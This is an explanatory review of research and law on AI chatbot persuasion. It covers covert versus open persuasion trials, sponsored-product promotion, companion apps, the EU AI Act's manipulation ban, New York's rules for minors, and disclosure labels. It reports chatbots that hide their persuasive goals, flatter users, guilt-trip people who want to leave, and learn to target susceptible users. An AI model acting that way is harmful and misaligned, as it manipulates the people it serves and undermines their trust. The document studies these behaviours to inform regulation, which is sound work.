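Researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's initial view without revealing that it was trying to change their mind. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

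Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The covert effect may be even smaller than the estimate. If the three groups were the same size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations, so the data would be compatible with no effect or with one of up to about 0.12. Adjusting for people's starting opinions would narrow that range. An effect of 0.12 would still be only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

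Timing could explain part of the gap. If the researchers measured the third group's opinions soon after the open conversation, they measured the effect near its peak. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the same share of the open conversation's effect lasted, 0.14 standard deviations would remain, which is still four times the covert effect.

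It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to secrecy, because Velez and colleagues did not compare the same arguments with and without concealment. An open conversation is about the policy from start to finish, but a chatbot that argues for it only when the subject comes up may get only a few chances in eight weeks, and has to fit its argument into an answer about something else. The study did compare two realistic ways of reaching people, which is useful for judging the danger to elections.

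### Is hidden influence the powerful kind?

The scare of 1957 grew from the assumption that hidden persuasion must be stronger because people can defend themselves only against persuasion they notice. Experiments on subliminal messages never gave that idea much support. Velez and colleagues' results are a serious problem for the same idea about chatbots, since the influence people could see was far more powerful.

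A shopping experiment gives a cleaner comparison, because the model had much the same opportunity to persuade whether or not it hid its purpose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

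| How the system promoted sponsored books | Share of people choosing one |
|---|---|
| Higher position in ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First position in a chatbot's suggestions, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to conceal that it was doing so | 40.7% |

Concealment made the chatbot about 20 percentage points less persuasive, presumably because a model that has to avoid obvious selling can't use its most persuasive language. But it also made the promotion harder to notice. Of the people who talked to the concealing chatbot, 14.6% reported any bias, compared with 22.3% of those who talked to the other persuasive chatbot.

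Even so, the concealing chatbot nearly doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, compared with ordinary search. Covert persuasion can therefore be effective in some settings, even though it was weak in the political experiment. People shopping for a book have asked for suggestions and may not strongly prefer one unfamiliar title to another, whereas Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to argue against an opinion people already held.

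The persuasion behind the 61.2% figure was also partly hidden. Nobody had told these shoppers that the chatbot was promoting anything, and most did not notice. When the researchers warned people in advance and labelled the sponsored books, the figure fell only slightly. Gemini's goals were also hidden in the Google DeepMind experiments, and it still changed people's minds about investments. An argument is probably weaker when a system has to disguise it or wait for an opportunity to make it, but hiding only its purpose does not seem to weaken it much.

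Chatbots could also use information that people do not know they are giving. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot argued with people wearing virtual-reality headsets and adapted to their heart rate and pupil size. The researchers told participants about this only before the third of four conversations. With 24 participants, the experiment is too small to reliably estimate how much such measurements add to persuasion, but it shows that a chatbot can use the kinds of measurements used in neuromarketing during a conversation.

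### Reasons to be cautious about the one-point result

Velez and colleagues tested only one method, argument, on one economic policy. A chatbot could instead leave out inconvenient facts, or flatter people whenever they moved in the desired direction. A trained model could also use methods its developers had not thought of. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, models learned to treat susceptible users differently from everyone else, and an average over 3,160 people could hide a large effect on a few dozen of them.

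*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when models were not told to persuade, their ordinary political slant had no detectable effect on the people who talked to them. The estimate was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers cared about. The same models did change people's views when told to argue for a side. The first result is good and reassuring evidence about accidental bias, but training that rewards persuasion might produce something closer to deliberate persuasion.

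A small effect can matter when the audience is very large. If a chatbot with 50 million users moved 1% of them on an issue, that would be 500,000 people, more than enough to decide a close election. Campaigns already pay for effects of this size. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* cites research in which campaign advertisements had an average estimated effect of 0.7 percentage points on people's choice of candidate, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

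The arithmetic in this objection is correct, but the result depends on the one-point effect being real and applying to all 50 million people. Many of them would never mention the policy, and others would already hold the view the company wanted to promote.

Velez and colleagues, by contrast, think survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that a person has to receive a message before they can accept it. If only one voter in 20 agreed to an open conversation that moved opinion by 21 points, the average effect on all voters would be about one point, the same as the effect of eight weeks of covert argument.

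Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in experiments have not turned into persuasion in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, suggests only that real influence may be harder to achieve. Simon's conclusion seems safer, because a small effect would be very hard to detect. A researcher would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 51%. Outside an experiment, there would usually be no comparison group.

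### Loneliness, dependence and spending

A companion chatbot might harm its users without changing their politics, by making them lonelier or more dependent on it. Researchers have begun to test this in longer trials. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT, by text or voice, for four weeks. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

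That pattern does not show that the chatbot made anyone lonely. The researchers assigned the type of conversation, but participants largely chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have chosen to talk longer. Every group also used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how people would have fared without one.

Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's behaviour more directly, by changing how much it sought a relationship with the user. According to a summary in *Tailored to you* (2026), this had some effect on people's attachment to it. Personalising the chatbot made people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool, but had no detectable effect on their social and emotional health. A company could therefore make people feel closer to its product without improving their social and emotional health.

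After choosing a book, participants in the book experiment could give it up for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The chatbots changed which book people picked, but the researchers found no sign that they made people value it more. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share of the persuasion groups who kept theirs was about five percentage points lower. The experiment involved a single free book, so it provides little evidence about spending by people who pay for an AI companion every month or buy it virtual gifts.

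None of these trials compared a model before and after training on engagement signals to measure the effect on users' loneliness, dependence or spending. Meta's randomised tests of its social chatbots used a similar method, but their main outcome was engagement over a week. The persuasion experiments also relied on people who had agreed to take part, mostly for a single conversation with an unfamiliar partner. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings that still need testing. In those settings, a chatbot has months to learn what keeps a particular person talking.

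## Would a bright-line ban work for trained models?

If a chatbot can learn over months what keeps a particular person talking, the most direct remedy is to ban the worst tactics it might learn. The EU has banned some manipulative AI techniques since February 2025, and New York will ban twelve kinds of chatbot behaviour towards minors from January 2027.

The argument for a ban rests on four premises:

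- A rule can name the technique in advance.
- An inspector can detect it.
- It has little legitimate use.
- The company knows whether it is using it.

When all of these conditions hold, a ban is easy to enforce, deprives the public of almost nothing and catches only companies that chose to break it. Nearly all of them held for the slogans that American broadcasters agreed not to flash in 1958, but they apply less well to the habits a model picks up in training.

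### From a flashed slogan to a warm tone

| | Can a rule name it? | Can an inspector detect it? | Little legitimate use? | Does the company know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashed slogan | Yes, by its duration | Yes, frame by frame | Yes, with rare exceptions | Yes, because somebody inserted it |
| Guilt-laden goodbye | Mostly | Yes, if it is common | Yes, outside fiction | Only if it tests for it |
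| Flattery | Only loosely | Often not from the reply alone | No | Only in general terms |
| Warm tone | No | There is no threshold to check | No | Usually, because it chose the tone |

Even hidden stimuli occasionally have honest uses. Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023), in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, describe an experiment in which faint vibrations in a car's seat and seat belt told drivers how much energy they were using. The drivers drove more economically, including those who said they had not noticed the vibrations. But a dashboard light could convey the same information, so these drivers would lose little under a ban.

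Of the trained habits, the guilt-laden goodbye is the best candidate for a ban. A legislator can describe it as a message that expresses hurt or loneliness because the user wants to leave. The main exception would be fiction, since someone writing a tragic romance with a chatbot may want the abandoned lover to beg.

How easily a test can detect a manipulative habit depends on how common the habit is. In the audit of companion apps, 200 goodbyes per app were enough because manipulation was frequent. If a chatbot used guilt in one goodbye in a thousand, a test of that size would have only an 18% chance of finding a single case. An inspector would need about 3,000 goodbyes for a 95% chance. The company would also have to find the habit by testing, whereas an editor who splices a frame into a film already knows it is there.

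Flattery is harder to identify because the same words can be flattery or deserved praise. An inspector can't judge "This is a wonderful essay" without reading the essay. Software can help check large numbers of replies, but it makes many mistakes when flattery is rare. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies are flattering, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. In 1,000 replies, it would flag 18 flattering ones and 49 others, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged replies would not be flattery.

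A warm tone would be a poor target for a bright-line ban, even though companies usually know about it because they often ask for it in the model's instructions. Nobody can say how warm is too warm, and a frightened patient asking about a diagnosis is better off with a kind answer than a cold one.

### The EU's ban, element by element

Violations of Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out conditions for a violation, all of which an authority must establish, along with a plausible causal link between them. The Commission approved the text in February 2025, but the covering communication, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), deferred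 formal adoption until the translations were ready.

For the ban to apply, the system must first use a technique that is subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive. In the European Commission's view, the ban covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, such as one that learned from data full of manipulation or one that learned to exploit human feedback. Under that view, a company mostly can't avoid the ban by arguing that trained persuasion isn't "purposefully" manipulative because nobody there wanted the tactic. It also does not matter whether a companion app learned from engagement training or from novels to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye.

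Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is still exempt if the company took appropriate precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. The guidelines do not explain how to tell an incidental habit from a learned one. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, suggest asking whether the behaviour raised the system's reward during training, and whether it forms a systematic pattern directed at some outcome or occurs by chance.

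An authority could apply part of this test by running the company's reward model on a farewell that uses guilt and on a plain one. In the worked example of the guilty goodbye, the farewell that used guilt scored 0.4 and the plain one 0.1, which would be good evidence of an incentive to use guilt. If the company had no reward model, the authority would have to compare versions of the chatbot from before and after training.

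The technique must also have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. The Act's first draft, in 2021, required intent. Veale and Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, pointed to the words "in order to" and noted that the draft protected people only from certain methods and certain kinds of vulnerability. Legislators later extended the ban to techniques that distort behaviour without that objective, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The European Commission adds that the objective may belong to the system itself. An authority therefore does not need incriminating messages like those that helped the FTC against Amazon.

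The guidelines borrow the test of material distortion from consumer law, which focuses on likely effects and the average person. If the manipulation is personalised, an authority may also consider its effect on a particular individual. This is useful against a model that behaves well with most people but exploits a susceptible 2%.

The last condition, significant harm, is the hardest to meet. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can build up over time. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A "one more thing" hook that leads to a minute and a half of unwanted chat would almost certainly not meet this condition.

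The European Commission says the ban covers some companion chatbots but not others. Its example of significant psychological harm is an app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, encouraging addiction-like behaviour and potentially suicidal behaviour. An app that uses a humanlike design and reads emotions to make users more engaged is outside the ban if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The two apps could send identical messages, so an authority would have to find out what happened to their users to tell them apart.

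Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that authorities could do this for slow harms. He discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot that had encouraged him. The man was already in despair, so attributing his death to the chatbot would be difficult. In less extreme cases, a chatbot might worsen someone's depression over months through exchanges that each look insignificant.

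Krook worked partly from a draft of the Act, and the guidelines address some of his concerns. An authority needs only a plausible or reasonably likely causal link, and it can act before the harm occurs. But it still has to connect ordinary-looking messages to a serious outcome that often has several causes. The company can reply that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that it took reasonable precautions.

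These conditions make Article 5(1)(a) only partly a bright line. "Appreciably", "materially" and "significant" are matters of degree, and the importance of precautions makes the article resemble a negligence rule. The ban on subliminal advertising is much simpler. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the guidelines present the two bans as complementary. Yet the same flashed slogan would be illegal in a television commercial as soon as it aired, but illegal in an AI system only if it were likely to distort behaviour and cause significant harm. The guidelines describe a lawful therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking.

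No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5(1)(a) by early December 2026. That is not strong evidence that companies comply, because member states did not have to name their enforcement authorities until August 2025 and these cases would be slow. Under the guidelines, authorities should also interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high.

The EU amended Article 5 of the AI Act in 2026 but did not make the ban on manipulation easier to apply. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that a regulation published on 24 July added two prohibitions, effective 2 December, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who have not consented.

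The new prohibitions show how to write a ban for a trained model. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, they cover systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. An inspector can test reproducibility by repeating a request and checking whether the same kind of output appears, without tracing its effect on anyone's decisions.

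A similar rule could work for replies that guilt-trip users for leaving. An inspector would say goodbye to the model a few hundred times and count how many replies did this. The rule would work less well for flattery, because inspectors would disagree about which replies were flattering.

### The dispute over "subliminal"

The older bans gave "subliminal" a fairly definite meaning, but the AI Act does not define it. Bermúdez and colleagues contrast a narrow definition, which covers only subliminal stimuli, with a broader one, which they favour. The broader definition also covers influence where people are likely to be unaware of the attempt to influence them, how it works, or its effect on their decisions, values or beliefs.

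They have three objections to the narrow definition. First, the draft Act's preamble referred to techniques that people cannot control or resist even if they are aware of them, and this description doesn't fit an invisible image well. Second, the same flash can be invisible to one person and visible to another, or visible to the same person when they are less tired. Third, the narrow definition leaves out the cases that worried people most. For example, Uber showed drivers who wanted to log off a clearly readable message about how close they were to an arbitrary earnings target, such as "$6 away from making $40".

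One objection to the broad definition is that it covers a great deal of ordinary communication. It counts influence as subliminal if people are unaware of how it works, and few people can explain how a film's music, a friend's tone of voice, a politician's choice of metaphor or a well-written charity appeal affects them.

Bermúdez and colleagues offer three replies. Many AI systems, such as those that compress video, do not affect people's decisions in a relevant way. A "technique" is a method that predictably leaves people unaware, so an occasional misunderstanding does not count. And the Act prohibits subliminal techniques only if they also distort behaviour and are likely to cause harm.

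These replies work better for factory software than for chatbots. The researchers count a message as subliminal if a company developed it through repeated A/B testing and personalisation to maximise its influence, because readers would not know how it worked. Training on approval or engagement shapes everything a chatbot says in a similar way. A clear explanation of photosynthesis and a goodbye that makes the user feel guilty for leaving could both count as subliminal, since users know equally little about why the model produced those words.

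A broad definition would do almost nothing to separate good replies from bad ones, so the distinction would depend entirely on distortion and harm. That would turn the ban into an effects-based standard, which may be sensible policy but gives up the main advantage of a ban.

The broad definition also made more sense when Bermúdez and colleagues proposed it. The draft they were interpreting prohibited only subliminal techniques, so a narrow reading would have left most manipulation untouched. The final Act lists manipulative and deceptive techniques separately, so legislators could have limited "subliminal" to stimuli that people do not perceive and still covered other manipulation.

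The European Commission nevertheless adopted wording very close to the broad definition. Most of its examples are traditional, such as brief flashes, masked sounds and hidden images, but it also includes misdirection and altering people's sense of time. Franklin and colleagues also support the broad definition, because people can notice a message without realising that it is manipulating them.

However, even the broad definition makes awareness the test, and awareness is an unreliable guide to manipulation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites the philosopher Michael Klenk's argument that manipulation need not be covert. Franklin and colleagues give the guilt trip as a standard example, since people often know what the other person is doing and give in anyway. The guilty goodbye can work the same way, so it better fits the Act's "manipulative" category, which covers influence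 that people notice but cannot resist.

### New York's twelve features

New York has passed a law much closer to a bright line. Governor Kathy Hochul signed Senate Bill 9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists twelve kinds of feature that operators may not provide to people under 18.

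| The chatbot may not | Where an enforcer would look |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions | Conversations |
| State or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role as an authority figure | Conversations |
| Present outputs as its own opinions or as emotional appeals | Conversations |
| Flatter the user or be sycophantic | Conversations, plus a judgement about whether praise or agreement was deserved |
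| Raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response | Conversations |
| Use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before | Conversations and stored user data |
| Deceive minors about being a machine that does not feel | Conversations |
| Simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general specifies | The attorney general's regulations |
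| Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug or alcohol abuse | Conversations |
| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals or suitable adults | Conversations |
| Optimise engagement in a way that overrides its safety guardrails | Conversations and the company's design records |
| Produce or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Conversations |

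The attorney general does not have to prove that anybody intended these features or that a child came to harm, so one transcript could be enough to show a violation. A goodbye that makes the user feel guilty about leaving would probably break several of the rules at once, because it claims feelings, implies a relationship and makes an emotional appeal.

The law would probably still allow a bland hook such as "One more thing before you go", which expresses no feeling and claims no relationship. The rule on engagement applies only when an output overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails, so it is weakest against a company that never built guardrails against prolonging conversations. Since hooks hold people longer than emotional pleas do, a company might drop the pleas, keep the hooks, and comply with the law while losing very little engagement.

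The law covers any generative AI system that holds a conversation and adapts to the user, so it applies to general assistants as well as companion apps. Tools for customer service, research or technical help are exempt only if they cannot discuss anything else. A separate exemption covers businesses' internal systems.

Operators must also check users' ages before offering the listed features. They may accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. They must offer more than one way of checking, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous, and delete the data afterward. An adult who refuses the check would get the children's version. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that these requirements leave companies little time to prepare.

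Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Courts can order refunds, damages and penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but the law does not specify whether violations are counted by message, user or feature. If each message counts, the operator of a chatbot that flattered 10,000 teenagers once each could face penalties of up to $250 million. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the penalties could also include shutting a chatbot down.

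Supporters wanted clear rules for products that children already use. The campaign group Common Sense Media says in its fact sheet on an earlier version, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), that sponsors wrote the bill with the state's attorney general, Letitia James. The Business Council of New York State raised the main objection in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, also about an earlier version, arguing that the definitions were too broad and would cover educational and general-purpose tools that benefit minors.

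The final text partly supports that objection. A chatbot could not frame its answer as an opinion when a 16-year-old asks which of two poems is better. If it learned of a user's peanut allergy on Monday, it could not use that information when suggesting a recipe on Tuesday. Popular AI (2026), in *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, asks where encouragement becomes flattery, which the law does not define. A cautious company might therefore make its chatbot curt with a teenager who has just solved a hard problem. These drawbacks come from the parts of the law where the premise of "little legitimate use" is false.

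Washington State's House Bill 2225 more directly targets tactics that keep people talking. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when minors use companion chatbots. The bill's examples include simulating loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave, and praising users excessively to foster attachment or prolong use. Oregon's Senate Bill 1546 also covers simulated distress when a minor tries to leave.

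Washington's wording interferes less with useful conversation than New York's because it allows ordinary praise. But an enforcer has to show what the praise was designed to do, which is difficult when nobody designed it. A company can also argue that its measures were reasonable. California requires audits of chatbots' risks to children and has banned addictive social media features for users under 16, according to Levy.

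### Banning the training signal

Legislators could instead ban the input that produces the tactics. For example, a law could bar companies from using the session length of anyone under 18 to train a chatbot or choose its replies. Such a law would not need to define guilt or flattery. It would also restore the premise that the company knows what it is doing, because engineers have to choose a reward even if they cannot predict what the model will learn from it. An inspector would examine training records, as a French inspector might ask why a company had booked a brain scanner.

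New York's law takes this approach in part. The 12-hour limit restricts which information a chatbot may use, regardless of what the chatbot says. Courts can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, which could cost the company far more than a fine. But none of the twelve categories expressly forbids training on children's session lengths.

An input ban is weak because companies can substitute other measures of engagement. If a law banned training on session length, a developer could reward the number of messages, return visits the next day or the chance of a reply. If it banned all of those, annotators could rank replies by how engaging they seemed, as Meta's did. A company could also remove every engagement signal from training, then test ten finished versions on the public and release the one that people used most.

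An imperfect substitute for a banned signal can recover most of the effect. Suppose a chatbot drafts five replies and can pick the one that would keep the user longest. By the formula used earlier for advertisements, this would lengthen the session by about 1.16 standard deviations. If the chatbot instead had to choose using a permitted signal that has a correlation of 0.6 with session length, the gain would fall to 0.70. Drafting 23 replies instead of five would bring it back to about 1.16.

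A narrow ban is easy to avoid, but a ban on any signal that predicts continued use would cover almost every sign of quality. People return to a tutor who explains fractions well, so correct answers predict return visits too. A ban that broad would stop developers from learning that a chatbot was useless, and a complete ban on user feedback would stop users from reporting dangerous answers with a thumbs-down.

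If the ban covered only children's data, a company could still train a model on adults' session lengths and give it to children. To prevent that, the law would also have to restrict which models children can use, and the company might need a separate model for minors. An input ban also wouldn't affect clingy habits that a model had learned from fiction.

Even so, a narrow input ban for children is probably worth having. Session length is a poor measure of whether a chatbot has helped a child, so developers would lose little by giving it up as a reward. Substitute rewards would be less direct, and a company that deliberately built one would leave records. The law should still let companies measure session length for safety, since without it they cannot identify a child who is talking to a chatbot all night.

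### Free speech

American courts may strike down some of these bans. Under the First Amendment, a rule that depends on what a message says usually has to survive strict scrutiny, which means the state must show that it has a compelling reason and that the rule is narrowly tailored to it. New York's bans on opinions, emotional appeals and flattery all depend on what the chatbot says, because an enforcer would have to read the words to know whether the operator had broken the law.

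A law does not pass that test just because it protects children. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because the research showed correlations but did not prove that the games caused harm. The evidence linking heavy chatbot use to loneliness, such as the four-week ChatGPT trial, is also largely correlational. Under a bright-line ban, the enforcer does not have to prove harm in each case, but the state might have to prove it once in court to keep the ban.

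One reply from defenders of the bans is that a chatbot's output may not be protected speech, because no person intends its meaning. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's death, declined to hold at that early stage that Character.ai's output was speech. The decision doesn't bind other courts. The argument also overlooks users, who have their own right to receive information, and developers who deliberately shape the views in a model's output.

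A more promising reply is that the state is regulating a product's design. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of posts as expression, but left open whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. A chatbot that picks whichever reply will prolong the session resembles such a feed. In September 2025 a federal appeals court largely let California restrict personalised feeds for minors, though it blocked a provision on displaying like counts. The design argument suits a ban on training signals much better than a ban on flattery, since an inspector could enforce the ban on training signals without reading any conversations.

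A court could overturn an input ban too. In another 2011 case, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions in their marketing. The Court treated the limit on using data as a restriction on speech, partly because it singled out marketers. A ban on training with children's session lengths would be easier to defend if it applied to every operator and every subject the chatbot might discuss.

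States can also rely on the rule that misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection. That rule would help against a companion that tells a child it is a real person in order to sell a subscription, but not much against one that gives a sincere-sounding compliment. Judge Whitehead's reasoning in the Judas Priest case would not help there either, because the child can read the compliment.

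The age checks raise a separate problem because they affect adults. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify ages, but that law concerned material that children had no right to see, and children do have a right to read opinions and praise.

New York's list could therefore survive in part. The bans on sexual material and on deceiving children about the chatbot's nature seem fairly secure, while those on opinions and flattery are the most vulnerable. The law has a severability clause, which tells courts to leave the rest in force if they strike down one part. If courts strike down the ban on flattery, the state would have no bright-line rule against flattery, the habit that training on approval is best known for producing.

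## Would disclosure work for trained models?

A state that cannot ban flattery could still require companies to warn people about it. American courts give governments more room to require short factual notices than to ban speech, and a notice doesn't remove anything useful from the market. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws requiring companies to tell users of companion chatbots that they are talking to an AI. The EU has required a similar notice for most chatbots since August 2026.

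A disclosure protects people only if they notice it, understand it, and can use it to resist the influence or leave. If half of users notice a disclosure, half of those understand it, and understanding it halves the chatbot's influence on them, the average influence falls by only 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

### Hidden messages and paid messages

In January 1958, Vicary offered to have stations announce subliminal messages in advance, but viewers could hardly have used such a notice. They would have known that a hidden message was coming, but not what it said or when it appeared, so they could not have evaluated it. If a station had also announced the wording, it would have had little reason to hide the message. Viewers could have switched off, but in the survey that May, most of those who had heard of the technique said they would watch anyway.

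Disclosure suits paid content much better. In 1912 Congress made newspapers that used cheap postal rates mark paid articles as advertisements. The Radio Act of 1927 made stations announce who had paid for a broadcast, and the Communications Act of 1934 kept the rule. A station normally knows whether it has taken money, and it can say who paid in one sentence. A listener who learns that a soap company paid for a talk on hygiene can take the talk less seriously. A ban would also have hurt the public, because advertising paid for the programmes.

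Radio stations had to announce when they were paid to air something, but in the 1950s record companies secretly paid disc jockeys to play their songs, and stations could not announce payments they did not know about. In 1960 Congress required the people who gave or took such payments to tell the station. A company that builds a companion app on another firm's model may know just as little about how that firm trained it, and a similar law could require the firm to tell the company.

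### Persuasion knowledge

The usual explanation of how such labels work is the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. They argued that people learn over their lives how others try to persuade them, and use this knowledge together with what they know about the subject and the persuader. Once someone recognises a remark as a tactic, its meaning changes. "That coat really suits you" seems kind until the customer remembers that the shop assistant earns commission. Friestad and Wright did not claim that people always resist a tactic they recognise, and the customer may still buy the coat.

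On this theory, a label should matter most when it reveals a motive people had not noticed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) cites supporting research on sponsored Facebook posts, in which labels added little where the intention to persuade was already obvious.

People also need attention to spare if they are to use a disclosure. In experiments that Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani published in 2000, people taking part in a sales conversation were less suspicious of the salesperson than observers were, unless the sales motive was obvious. Many people miss labels. When Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed people a labelled advertisement in the style of a news article, fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising.

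### Telling people that it is an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The message raised support for the policy by an average of 9.74 points out of 100.

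The AI label made almost no difference to how much the message persuaded readers. Those who saw it shifted their views 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), and 1.04 points less than those who thought a human expert had written the message (−2.89 to 0.80). Of the readers who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that an AI was the author, so few had overlooked it.

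Labelling a text as AI-written can affect how much readers trust it without affecting how much it persuades them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of 3,861 British adults read a news article about universal basic income. Labelling the article as written by ChatGPT lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. The label also made readers less interested in the policy, but had no detectable effect on their support for it.

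In some experiments, however, disclosure did reduce persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes one in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI rather than a human as the author. The largest effect comes from a sales experiment by Luo and colleagues. Disclosing that the sales agent was an AI cut purchases by over 79%, according to *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026). The agent sold by telephone, so customers could easily have taken it for a person, and they could hang up once they knew.

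Users of a chatbot website usually know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked 1,500 British adults to discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for one side. At least 98% of every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, including the group that saw no label saying so. Almost 30% of that group remembered seeing a label.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

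Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested a more informative notice. One group saw a prominent AI label modelled on the EU's design. Another saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position to argue for, the method to use and an order to conceal its goal. Everyone talked to the same chatbot.

| Notice | Average change in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
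| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label plus the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

People who saw the instructions argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. This is good evidence that a notice about purpose can work. But half of the effect remained even when the notice told people exactly what was about to happen, and in ordinary use many people would not read such a notice. If only one user in five read it, the average change would fall from 12.6 points to about 11.3.

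The experiment may also understate the benefit, because participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot. Outside an experiment, some people would read the notice and close the window.

In Salvi and colleagues' book-shopping experiment, by contrast, warning people and labelling the sponsored books hardly reduced the chatbot's influence. The results might differ because people with a view on a policy have a reason to resist a campaign, while people choosing a free book may not care who sponsored it.

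An equally informative notice about trained persuasion would be difficult to write. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the instructions because somebody had written them, but a company whose chatbot has learned to make departing users feel guilty has none to quote. The company could describe the behavior instead, if it knew about it.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested a notice of that kind in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no banner above the chat, and others saw one identifying the chatbot as AI. For two more groups, the banner added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and for one of those groups it also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

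The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning significantly changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

The contrast between trust and influence is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, and reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11. Only the drop in perceived objectivity was statistically significant, but the two effects could easily be the same size. The evidence on making amends supports the contrast better, because those estimates were close to zero. Even an effect of 0.09 would be small, moving an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th.

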